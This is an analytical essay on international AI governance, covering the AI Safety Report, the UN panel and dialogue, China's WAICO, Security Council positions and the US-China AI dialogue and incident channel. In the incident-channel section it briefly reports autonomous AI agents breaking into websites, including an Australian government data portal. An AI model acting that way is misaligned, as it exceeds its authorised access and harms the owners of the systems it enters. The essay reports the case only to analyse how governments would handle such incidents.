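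The panel has nominees from 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. The countries include China, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Kenya, so the panel is much broader than the testing Network. The United States has no nominee on it. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) listed a panel from 30 countries and named the US Commerce Department. Bengio said the United States commented on drafts of the 2026 edition but declined to back the final version. It is unclear whether the United States objected to the content or was withdrawing from international commitments in general.

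Even the governments that took part endorsed the report less fully than governments endorse an IPCC report when they approve it. Under its disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual writer, or any government that supported it. British and Indian ministers wrote forewords, where they could add their own emphasis without changing the findings. The Indian minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, used his to link AI safety to inclusion and fair access to computing power.

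The AI report presents disagreement as scientific uncertainty and doesn't link positions to countries. For example, it lists a slowdown, continued progress at the present rate and dramatic acceleration as plausible paths for AI up to 2030. Its account of the process mentions no vote or dissenting footnotes. Readers can therefore see which questions are unsettled, but not whether the Chinese nominee, for instance, disputed a passage on cyberattacks.

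### Ownership against independence

Government approval appears to make a scientific report harder to dismiss, but it does not commit any government to the findings. Supporters argue that governments which have agreed to every sentence will find it hard to disown the result, and *Governmental Approval* (De Pryck and Hulme, 2022) describes this as member states gaining ownership of the content. Negotiators do rely on IPCC findings in the climate talks, and the Paris Agreement calls for the "best available science" when countries review their progress. But in December 2018, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming at the UN talks, weeks after the panel had approved its summary.

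The American decision on the AI report shows both the weakness and the strength of that report's method. The country with the leading AI developers could walk away without having agreed to a single finding, but the report still came out. In an IPCC session, an American delegate could have objected to passages until the chair cut them. Other governments did take notice of the AI report. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) presents the findings on a government website and names Australia's panel member. This is modest evidence of influence, since publicising a report is much easier than acting on it.

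Independence also lets the writers drop topics without government approval. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. For 2026 the writers narrowed the scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement broader work such as that of the UN's scientific panel on AI. They had consulted widely, and a narrower report may well be better. But a government that wanted to keep bias in the report had no vote on the matter, whereas IPCC members approve the outline of each report before the authors start. Almost all the writers with a listed affiliation work in North America or Europe. If Crippa and Bayer are right about career incentives, the governments there might have some influence without asking for it, though the evidence for this comes only from climate reports.

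The AI report takes much less time to produce than a full IPCC assessment, which takes about six years. Approval sessions are a small part of that time because each lasts only a week or two, though the rounds of government review add more. A yearly AI report could probably include a session to approve a short summary and leave the full text to the writers.

The bigger risk would come from how governments used that summary. Delegates fight over IPCC texts because they expect to meet the same words again in the climate talks, and no comparable negotiation depends on the AI report yet. If a standard or treaty tied a limit on models to the report's findings, companies and ministries would consider how each sentence could harm them. Delegates who now offer technical feedback might then demand a right to approve the text.

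One safeguard would be to publish every deletion with the names of the countries that asked for it. The threat of a footnote was enough to change Saudi Arabia's position in 1995. The same threat might not have worked in 2014, when the objectors had allies and were willing to defend their position openly, but readers of the summary would at least have known that something was missing and which countries had wanted it removed.

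## The UN dialogue and China's World AI Cooperation Organization

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting open to every government. China has added the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which is also open to any state and whose founding agreement 29 countries signed in July 2026. Wide membership addresses the complaint that a testing club of ten members leaves out most of the world, but it also makes agreement harder. Neither the Dialogue nor WAICO has yet had to get its members to agree on a common standard.

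### Forty scientists and a two-day meeting

An advisory group that Guterres convened in 2023 proposed the two UN bodies. Member states endorsed them in 2024 as part of the Global Digital Compact, and the General Assembly set them up through resolution 79/325, according to Camelli and de Mooij's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026).

The panel has 40 members. IT-Online reports that the UN chose them from more than 2,600 candidates through an open call and an independent review. They come from every region and serve in a personal capacity, independent of governments, companies and the UN. Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa of the Philippines. The panel's task is to give the Dialogue impartial evidence on the risks and opportunities of AI.

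The panel released a preliminary report a week before the Dialogue met, warning that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. According to Stokel-Walker, the panel also cautioned that the evidence governments need to make policy may arrive too late to use. Because Bengio chairs both the panel and the AI Safety Report, agreement between them would be weaker confirmation than agreement between two unconnected groups. The panel does draw on more of the world, though, than the AI Safety Report, whose writers mostly work in North America and Europe.

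The Dialogue lasts two days a year and takes place alongside another summit. The first was in Geneva in July 2026, and the second should follow in May 2027. In October 2025 the president of the General Assembly appointed Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the ambassadors to the UN from El Salvador and Estonia, to co-chair the Dialogue.

Every government has an equal seat in the Dialogue, and developing countries are full participants. But the General Assembly designed it as a "non-negotiating" format, in which governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups compare practices and discuss the panel's evidence. Because there is no treaty to draft, an equal seat only gives governments an equal chance to speak. Delegates can't block a sentence, as they can in the IPCC, or vote down a draft, as they can in SC 42.

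The General Assembly also gave the Dialogue no new money from the UN's regular budget, so it relies on voluntary contributions and staff from existing offices. Governments that can pay for preparatory work may have more influence over it than others, even though all have equal seats.

In Geneva, an interviewer asked Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, how the UN could give poorer countries real power over the rules for AI and not just "a performative seat at the table". She conceded that it is almost impossible to get 193 member states to agree.

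Camelli and de Mooij still hope for an agreed text. They propose a "Global AI Governance Roadmap" with six annexes, including a common framework for testing frontier models, a plan for sharing computing power and data, and a way to make national rules compatible. Governments would negotiate and carry out the roadmap, with the work spread over the first two Dialogues. But the Dialogue's mandate does not include negotiation, so member states would have to change it or settle the text elsewhere. Either option would bring back the problem Baerbock described.

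### What governments asked for

Before the Geneva meeting, the UN held six months of consultations and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Capacity-building means helping countries get the skills, equipment and institutions they need to use and govern AI. Transparency, accountability and human oversight also ranked high. More than 500 submissions asked for the process to continue after July.

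These results rank the priorities but don't show how far apart they were. The people and organisations that responded were also self-selected. Governments can have supplied only a small share of the 1,500 submissions, because one from each of the 193 member states would make up less than 13% of the total.

The governments' answer is still understandable. Camelli and de Mooij cite figures from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technology, showing that more than 150 countries have no AI computing hub. American and Chinese companies run more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work. A minister in a country without a hub would see little immediate benefit from a rule on testing frontier models, even though a misused model could do harm there too.

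A forum with equal seats will tend to put capacity-building ahead of limits on frontier models, because few of its members have a frontier developer. It could still reach an agreement on safety. In Putnam's terms, combining two proposals can create an overlap between what each side will accept, even if neither proposal has one alone. Suppose one group of governments will accept a common severity scale only if it also gets cheap computing time, while another will pay for the computing time only if it gets the scale. Each proposal would fail by itself, but together they could pass. The Roadmap's annexes would allow such trades, but a dispute over one annex could hold up the others.

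The two leading AI powers took different positions in Geneva. According to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), citing Reuters, the United States argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs. China presented its cheap, open-source models as a public good that could narrow inequality between countries. This pitch directly addressed the issue governments had ranked first.

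Camelli and de Mooij warn that small states may have to negotiate with companies as well as other governments, since companies control most of the models, data and computing power. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that states still have the decisive say in such forums, from setting the agenda to carrying out commitments. This describes formal authority well, but it is less reassuring for a government that depends on a foreign company to supply what the agreement promises.

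### The AI for Good commission

In the same week, the ITU launched a separate body, the AI for Good Global Commission, at its own summit. Rwandan president Paul Kagame, Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff and ITU head Doreen Bogdan-Martin presented it. The commission has more than 40 members, including heads of state, UN leaders and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese company ZTE. Neither the American nor the Chinese government is a member.

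The ITU left civil society and academics off the commission. In an open letter, critics objected that "AI governance cannot be shaped solely by state and corporate perspectives". Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics, a signatory, told Stokel-Walker that civil society groups work with people whom AI has harmed and are often the first to hear from them. Giulio Coppi of Access Now, a digital rights group, complained that the Dialogue had warned of humanitarian risks while the summit spent the week hearing what industry means by "good". Access Now planned a "Not AI for Good" event in response.

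The commission cannot make rules. Its job is to expand access, build trust and narrow digital divides, and much of that work requires people who control budgets and networks. The exclusion is therefore less serious than it would be in a committee that writes standards. It still makes trust harder to build, since people with reason to distrust an AI system are unlikely to be convinced by a group made up of those who sell and govern it.

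Its model is the Broadband Commission, which the ITU and UNESCO set up in 2010. After 15 years of the commission's advocacy, about a quarter of the world's population was still offline. This suggests that voluntary pledges from prominent people won't close the gap quickly, although it doesn't show what would have happened without the commission.

The ITU also writes technical standards, so the UN already has a text on testing AI. In March 2025 the ITU adopted recommendation F.748.44 on benchmarking foundation models, which are general models that developers adapt for many uses. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-backed institute, leads the effort to turn the recommendation into a working test system. At the 2026 summit the ITU added groups on robots and other embodied AI, under Chinese leadership. It also added groups on verifying the identity of AI agents,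 backed by Huawei, the French company Thales, and the French and Korean governments, among others.

Chinese organisations therefore seem to have a stronger position in this part of the ITU than in SC 42, where they lead one of the five main working groups. Arnaud Taddei, an executive at the American company Broadcom who chairs an ITU study group on security, said China had planned and organised for this work while many Western executives no longer knew what the ITU was. A government that wants to test models may soon have to choose between guidance from the Network of testing institutes, which relies on an American document, and a Chinese-led ITU system.

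### A global regulator at the Security Council

On 23 September 2026 the UN Security Council discussed AI at a high-level meeting in New York. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reports what four of its five permanent members wanted:

| Country | Speaker | Position |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Michael Kratsios, White House science adviser | Opposed a global regulatory body; governments should build their own expertise and share best practices |
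| France | Jean-Noël Barrot, foreign minister | Wanted an international framework to regulate AI |
| United Kingdom | Ed Miliband, foreign secretary | Would not leave public protection to technology companies; would put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 |
| China | Fu Cong, UN ambassador | Wanted stronger regulatory frameworks, emergency response and cross-border cooperation |

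Only the American position directly addresses a global regulator, so the division is not simply the United States against everyone else. A French framework could be a treaty that national authorities enforce, and China asks for stronger frameworks without saying who would run them. Britain's plan would take the subject to the G20, where most countries have no seat of their own.

The American position is also compatible with bodies like the testing Network, whose members share methods but don't set binding rules. This approach, however, depends on governments having expertise to share. Most have no institute like CAISI, and CAISI's budget is small.

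American opposition matters partly because each permanent member of the Security Council can veto a substantive decision, so the United States could stop the Council from creating a regulator. Other states could still found one by treaty, the way the International Atomic Energy Agency was founded, but it would have no right to enter an American laboratory or see an unreleased American model unless the United States joined. It could regulate the sale of models in its members' markets, which would give it some leverage over American companies but little knowledge of what they were building.

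The experts and executives who briefed the Council mostly proposed measures that don't require a regulator. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Altman asked for common standards for assessing frontier models' capabilities and risks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with systems that let states check each other's compliance. Several speakers also proposed shared reporting of AI incidents.

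A ban on AI-made bioweapons would probably be easier to agree on than a limit on capabilities, because no government openly claims a right to such weapons. Checking compliance would be harder, since a model that can help design a vaccine may also be able to help design a pathogen. Inspectors would need to see much of the model, which would raise many of the objections governments now make to a regulator.

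### WAICO's agreement

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed WAICO in July 2025. Foreign minister Wang Yi and representatives of 28 other countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, with Guterres in attendance. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation, headquartered in Shanghai, that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and promotes international cooperation and governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

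Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) names eight more countries that signed at the end of July. Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries* lists the first 29. Supercar Blondie is a car and technology website, but its list matches TNW's regional totals.

| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30 or 31 July |
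|---|---|---|
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |

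By November China counted 38 founding members, about a fifth of the UN's membership. None of the 37 countries in the table belongs to the G7 or the EU. India, the most populous developing country, is also missing. Kenya also belongs to the Network of testing institutes.

Members' descriptions add detail about the organization's aims. *Казахстан стал учредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества по искусственному интеллекту*, from the Kazakh legal news site Zakon.kz, mentions common approaches to governance and standards, and the safe development of AI for civilian purposes only. *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, from the Russian business site Клерк.ру, adds the coordination of national strategies, joint research and education, and help with using AI in industry and medicine.

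Kazakhstan invited public comment on the agreement until 15 July, the day before the ceremony. The consultation could have persuaded Kazakhstan not to sign, but it was badly timed for changing the text, because an objection made on the last day would have had to reach 28 other governments overnight.

According to Клерк.ру, Russia's foreign ministry has published the agreement. But the official summaries and press reports do not describe WAICO's governing organs or funding, or give the number of ratifications it needs. They also do not explain its voting rules, including whether each member has one vote and whether China has a veto.

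China was the first to ratify the agreement. Its legislature's standing committee approved it on 6 November, less than four months after the signing, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Russia followed with a government decree, which Вести.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* reported on 18 November. The decree instructs the foreign ministry to notify China, which as depositary keeps the official record of who has joined. Клерк.ру says that the agreement takes effect on 26 November 2026, but it gives the same date for the decree, so the date may apply only to the decree.

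WAICO had a founding agreement but was not yet operating when Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun discussed it on 9 November. He said China would keep pushing to get it into operation, with a focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for developing countries. 第一财经, a Chinese business news outlet, reported his remarks in *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026).

### Scoring fifteen institutions

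A month before the signing, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared the proposal with 14 other international AI instruments and institutions. They read each one's public documents and scored the emphasis on various principles as 0, 0.5 or 1. Five of those scores go into an index of orientation:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

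A positive score means an institution leans towards sovereignty and development, and a negative score means it leans towards rights and safety. WAICO scored +2.0, which could come from full marks for sovereignty, development and openness (3 in total) minus one point for safety.

The researchers also scored breadth of membership from 0 for a closed club to 1 for a body that any state can join, emphasis on development from 0 to 2, and formalisation from 0 to 5. An institution gets one point of formalisation each for a public charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. Nine of the 15 cases show the pattern:

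| Case | Entry | Orientation | Breadth | Development | Formalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | Any state | +2.0 | 1.00 | 2 | 1 |
| China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative | Any state | +1.5 | 1.00 | 2 | 1 |
| BRICS statement | Club | +2.0 | 0.40 | 2 | 1 |
| African Union strategy | Regional | +1.5 | 0.33 | 2 | 2 |
| UNESCO recommendation | Any state | +1.0 | 1.00 | 2 | 3 |
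| UN panel and Dialogue | Any state | 0.0 | 1.00 | 2 | 3 |
| Global Partnership on AI | Shared values | −1.0 | 0.50 | 1 | 4 |
| Network of testing institutes | Shared values | −1.0 | 0.25 | 0 | 3 |
| EU AI Act | Regional | −2.0 | 0.33 | 0 | 5 |

Guey and colleagues conclude that WAICO would fill a gap in international AI governance. Western-led bodies admit countries that share certain values and focus on rights and safety. UN bodies are open to all countries but base their work on human rights. The African Union and BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, put development first but limit who can join. Only WAICO and the 2023 Chinese declaration it builds on combine open entry, no test of political values and a development-first agenda.

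The position may be less empty than this suggests. UNESCO's recommendation has the same scores as WAICO for breadth and development, and falls short of the Chinese declaration on orientation by half a point, the smallest step a coder can make. If a second reader scored the recommendation 0.5 lower for rights, it would reach +1.5 and join the two Chinese entries. Guey and colleagues acknowledge that others might score some cases differently, and they have not yet tested whether independent coders would agree.

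The formula is also skewed towards sovereignty and development. It adds three principles and subtracts two, so orientation runs from −2 to +3, and a balanced document that gave full weight to all five would score +1 instead of 0. Openness may count twice, since a founding text that promises it can raise both the orientation score and the breadth score.

WAICO's breadth score is based on which countries may join, rather than which have joined. WAICO therefore scores 1 with 38 signatories, while the African Union's strategy scores 0.33 even though it covers 55 countries. This is defensible as a measure of the rules, but it means that WAICO's special position depends on a promise to admit more countries, since the BRICS statement has the same orientation score.

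The researchers coded that promise from the proposal, before any country had signed, while several of the other texts had already been negotiated. Founding declarations tend to be broad, and negotiation adds detail. The signed agreement refers to the purposes of the UN Charter, which include promoting respect for human rights. A coder who gave half a point for this reference could reduce WAICO's orientation score to +1.5. The agreement and the list of signatories should also raise its formalisation score.

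The choice of cases matters because more than 100 bodies deal with AI governance. Guey and colleagues chose prominent examples from four blocs and left out the ITU, which has near-universal membership and works on the digital divide. They argue the ITU would sit near the centre of their map because it is a technical agency within the UN. That seems reasonable for the ITU as a whole, though they didn't score it.

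Four of the five researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and the fifth is in Brazil, another founding member. They declare no competing interests and have released their data so that others can redo the coding. Their affiliations are a reason to check the close scoring decisions, such as UNESCO's, but don't show that any of those scores is wrong.

### Excluded states or Chinese influence

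Guey and colleagues think WAICO will probably act as a coordinator for developing countries, which would agree on a common position there and take it to larger forums. They say it could also compete with the Western clubs or complement the UN, but they find the evidence for a coordinator strongest.

Many states have reason to want one. Camelli and de Mooij count 118 countries outside the existing international initiatives on AI governance. None of the eight Western and like-minded bodies in the coding study focuses mainly on development, although governments ranked capacity-building first in their submissions to the UN. *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in China's state-run *Economic Daily* (经济日报), makes the same complaint about under-representation. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), Guterres said at the launch that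 every nation needs a seat at the table and called WAICO a "natural development" of China's earlier initiative.

Others see WAICO mainly as a way to extend Chinese influence. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*, an Indian article on the 2025 proposal, presents it as a counterweight to American-led rule-making and describes plans to offer training, research partnerships and open-source models. Countries that built public services on those models might later prefer standards that suited the models. China proposed the organisation, hosts it and keeps its treaty records. An Asian diplomat told Reuters that China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries", which suggests some doubt that it does.

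Hosting WAICO does little by itself to show that China controls it, since the United States hosts the UN and France hosts the OECD without controlling every decision made there. WAICO's members also don't look like a bloc that simply follows China. Kazakhstan wants access to expertise and a way to narrow its technological gap. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia also belong to the Global Partnership on AI, and Kenya helped the Western-led institutes test models. These four had not been shut out of existing bodies, so exclusion can't fully explain why they signed, and they may want support from more than one side.

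To test its interpretation, the coding study predicts that WAICO's members will mostly be developing countries absent from Western-led bodies, that its agreement will set no political condition for entry, and that few members will also belong to the Global Partnership. The first and third predictions have largely come true, and the official summaries mention no political condition. But all three would also be true if China had created WAICO to gather friendly governments around itself, so they don't help decide between the two interpretations.

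WAICO's voting rules and funding would be better evidence of China's influence over it. If each member has one vote and all contribute to the budget, China will need to persuade the others before WAICO adopts a position. If China pays for most of the staff and training, smaller members may hesitate to oppose it, whatever the voting rules are.

A caucus of this size could also affect other standards bodies. Suppose 49 countries vote for a draft on AI incidents in SC 42 and 17 WAICO members vote against it with technical comments. The draft fails because just over a quarter of the votes are negative, which is enough to block it. WAICO has more than twice that many signatories, though some may lack a national standards body with a vote, and nothing obliges them to vote together. If 17 did, they could insist on changes, whether they shared a problem or one government had persuaded the other 16.

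## The US-China dialogue on advanced AI

China is not in the Network of testing institutes and the United States has not joined WAICO, but the two governments have been talking directly about AI since May 2026. By late November they had agreed to hold a regular dialogue and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The American side says they had also reached an understanding about military decisions. They have not written a shared standard, although the channel would need at least a shared definition of an incident.

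### From Beijing to Shenzhen

During Trump's state visit to China in mid-May, he and Xi Jinping agreed to start the dialogue, and the South China Morning Post (2026) reported Beijing's confirmation a few days later. The one notable precedent was a 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans must keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons, but The Standard notes that little further cooperation followed.

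Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng then created the dialogue, according to *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, a Bloomberg report in Mint. Bessent is the lead American official on relations with China. He and Vice Premier He apparently lead the dialogue, though neither government's September text names a head of delegation. Both are economic officials, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the September AI discussions as part of trade consultations. This probably helped the subject reach national leaders quickly, but it also means that the people who test models, at CAISI or its Chinese counterparts, have had no visible part in the talks.

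Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Afterwards, both governments announced the dialogue and the channel, and said the next exchange would take place in or before November.

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He added that nobody should have illusions about the countries' differences.

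Six days later the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected. Mint reports that Bessent's own department wrote the rule with the National Security Council. Trump and Xi met on 19 November, the second day of the Asia-Pacific summit, and left disputes unresolved, including those over AI chips and export controls, according to Ng (2026) in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

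At the meeting, Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks. Trump said afterwards that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", and on 20 November he spoke of "joint guardrails" without saying what they were. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent*, an Epoch Times article, that the White House had not answered a request for more information about the agreement when the article was published.

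The dialogue has therefore started, at least between the leaders. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) had taken the November date to refer to the Shenzhen meeting. Reports of that meeting describe neither a separate session of AI officials nor a working incident channel. The leaders' next chance to announce such a channel is the G20 summit in Miami in December.

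### Two names for one agreement

Each government published its own list of results from the September summit. The Korea Times quotes the White House fact sheet, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese list.

| Point | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
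| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| The new term | Both leaders agreed to use it | Not mentioned |

Apart from the terms, the sentences match so closely that officials probably worked from one text. Trump had announced the switch to "super intelligence" on 22 September, two days before the leaders' talks, and wrote afterwards that Xi "seemed to like" it. The Chinese foreign ministry would neither confirm nor deny this. It said that China "respects the US side's wording", according to The Straits Times' *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI*. The reply was polite to Trump and left China free to keep using "AI".

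Both leaders could then present the result at home in their own terms, which Putnam described as useful in any negotiation with two audiences. Trump could tell Americans that Xi had accepted his vocabulary and that the United States was still ahead in a race where "whoever wins SI wins". His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, could support the dialogue and still warn that it must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Chinese officials stressed cooperation between equals. Xi said the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other (Hindustan Times, *'Respect, fairness, reciprocity'*).

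The nouns in the American and Chinese texts may not cover the same systems, though it would have been foolish to lose the agreement over that difference. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. American federal documents now use the term for all AI, but Trump signed the order requiring this four days after the White House released its fact sheet. An official who wanted to keep an embarrassing failure quiet could argue that the channel did not apply to an ordinary hacking agent because it was not a "super intelligence". That argument would be harder to make from the Chinese text.

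Trump said that he and Xi discussed superintelligence in Shenzhen without specifically defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a news aggregator's summary. The lack of a definition hardly matters in a general discussion, where either side can raise what it likes. It matters more in an emergency, when somebody has to decide within hours whether to call the other side.

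### The incident channel, step by step

OpenAI has acknowledged that its autonomous agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. A similar case could involve the United States and China, for example if an American company's agents broke into a Chinese port's network during a test. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, an AFP explainer in The Straits Times, quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who thinks it is unclear how, in a case between the two countries, either government would assure the other that it was not carrying out a deliberate attack.

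Someone would first have to decide whether this was an incident. Stan reports that the United States originally proposed alerts for incidents that amount to national security threats. The September texts don't mention that limit and may have dropped it. Bessent's November speech referred to "serious" incidents. The port would probably meet all of these tests, but a break-in at a public data portal might meet only the loosest one. Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder whom AFP consulted, asks whether a stolen model or a market crash would count. SC 42's draft standard on incident reporting would include near misses, but nobody has said whether the channel covers them.

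The American government would also need to know what had happened. Unless the Super Intelligence Force's review leads to a legal duty to report such breaches, the company might investigate for days before telling anyone, and the Chinese port might discover the intruder first.

Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) summarises the plan as a direct channel through which either nation can promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models. On the most natural reading, the country whose model caused the incident gives the alert, so the United States would notify China. As summarised, the plan allows this but doesn't require it. The summary also doesn't explain what China should do if it detects the agents first and wants to ask about them.

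| Element | What is public | What is unspecified |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | "AI" or "SI" incidents; "serious" ones in Bessent's speech | Definition, severity threshold, treatment of near misses and thefts |
| Sender and receiver | The two governments | The office at each end; who calls when the victim finds out first |
| Obligation | Either side can send an alert | Whether it must |
| Speed | "Promptly" | A deadline; whether staff are on duty at all hours |
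| Content | Nothing | Which model, what damage, what evidence |
| Follow-up | Nothing | A reply, an investigation, shutting down the model, telling other countries |

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, also found it unclear what kind of notice each side would give. That may be the hardest part to settle. A government that reports an accident also admits responsibility, so it has a reason to stay silent if it expects retaliation. The government receiving the report has a reason to doubt it, because a state that had attacked on purpose could say the same thing. Logs of the agents' actions would make the claim more believable, but they might also reveal how an unreleased model works.

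Xinhua's list also includes a separate plan for the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". If the agents had entered a naval network beside the port, officials might not have known which line to use, or might have sent different messages on each.

A working phone line between the two governments would be an improvement even without a definition of what warrants a call, since officials can use their judgment. The lack of rules would matter most when one government would prefer not to call.

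### The understanding on military decisions

On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He also said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* gives a third version from the same interview, that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement.

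These are different rules. If a commander approves an operation and software then selects 500 targets without further approval, this satisfies the third version, since a person launched the operation, but breaks the first, which covers any decision the system makes. If an officer approves all 500 targets with one click, a human is "involved" in every decision without having examined any of them.

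VOA reported that the understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks. The closest passage in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), an account by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, says Xi asked the two countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control. This is compatible with what Bessent described, but it is a general principle that could apply equally to a chatbot. The public evidence for a specific military commitment is therefore one American official's account.

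Trump and Xi's understanding on AI was oral, although they were able to put other commitments in writing. On the same day in Shenzhen, they and Vladimir Putin issued a declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", as Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports. Perhaps Trump and Xi had no time to draft a text on AI, or their armed forces would not accept one. An oral understanding also lets each government describe it differently later. By 28 November, neither government had publicly explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

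Both militaries have reasons to interpret it narrowly. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so they can act before an opponent does. He fears that commanders under pressure will come to rely on whatever the AI recommends. In September the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Senator Mark Kelly has introduced two bills meant to preserve human judgment and accountability in the American military, but Congress has not passed them.

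The 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons was narrower and easier to apply, because firing a nuclear weapon is unmistakable, while "major military action" is open to interpretation. Liao points to a lack of concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start or escalate a war. Working through some together would be a good use of the dialogue, since officials from both countries could find out before a crisis whether they mean the same thing by "major military action."

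### What two countries can settle for the rest

The argument for bilateral talks is that the two countries with the most advanced AI can agree on things that a larger group could not. Four months after deciding to talk, they had a named dialogue and a promised channel. By contrast, the UN Dialogue has no mandate to negotiate, and SC 42 spent more than three years on a management standard. The two countries may also be the only ones whose agreement on military decisions is essential. WAICO, at least in the Kazakh description, covers only civilian AI.

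Trump rejects "any form of globalist regulation", and Stan reports that the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, so an agreement with China alone may also be the most that this administration will accept. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve AI talks with China. But Chan considers an arms-control treaty for AI very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

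The speed of the talks is weak evidence of what two countries can achieve, because the United States and China have mostly postponed the difficult questions. Ten governments in the testing Network have at least published a method that evaluators can follow, while the United States and China have not yet published a definition of an incident. The exchange on testing methods that Bessent expected has produced no public text.

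Other countries can fairly object that they would have to live with rules they did not help write. If American and Chinese officials agreed on how to test a model before release, most leading developers would have to take that method into account, and other governments would receive models tested by it. Those governments could still demand more before allowing a model into their markets, but a small country has little leverage over a developer that can do without its customers. The American request to the G20 strengthens the objection because it discourages the forum where several of these governments could have raised it.

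A more immediate problem is that AI agents can cause damage anywhere, while a US-China channel only works for incidents between those two countries. In the incident involving Australia's data portal, the agents were American and the victim was Australian, so nothing in the September texts would have required anyone to tell Australia.

How much it matters that other countries have no vote depends on what the United States and China decide. The 2024 paper on safety institutes and standards suggested a US-China group for incident response plans, which still seems a sensible division of work. A hotline or a limit on their own armed forces would mainly commit the two governments themselves, and other countries would benefit from it. A definition of harm or a testing threshold would affect other countries much more. The objection would therefore apply more strongly to a treaty council led by the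 two countries, which some have proposed.

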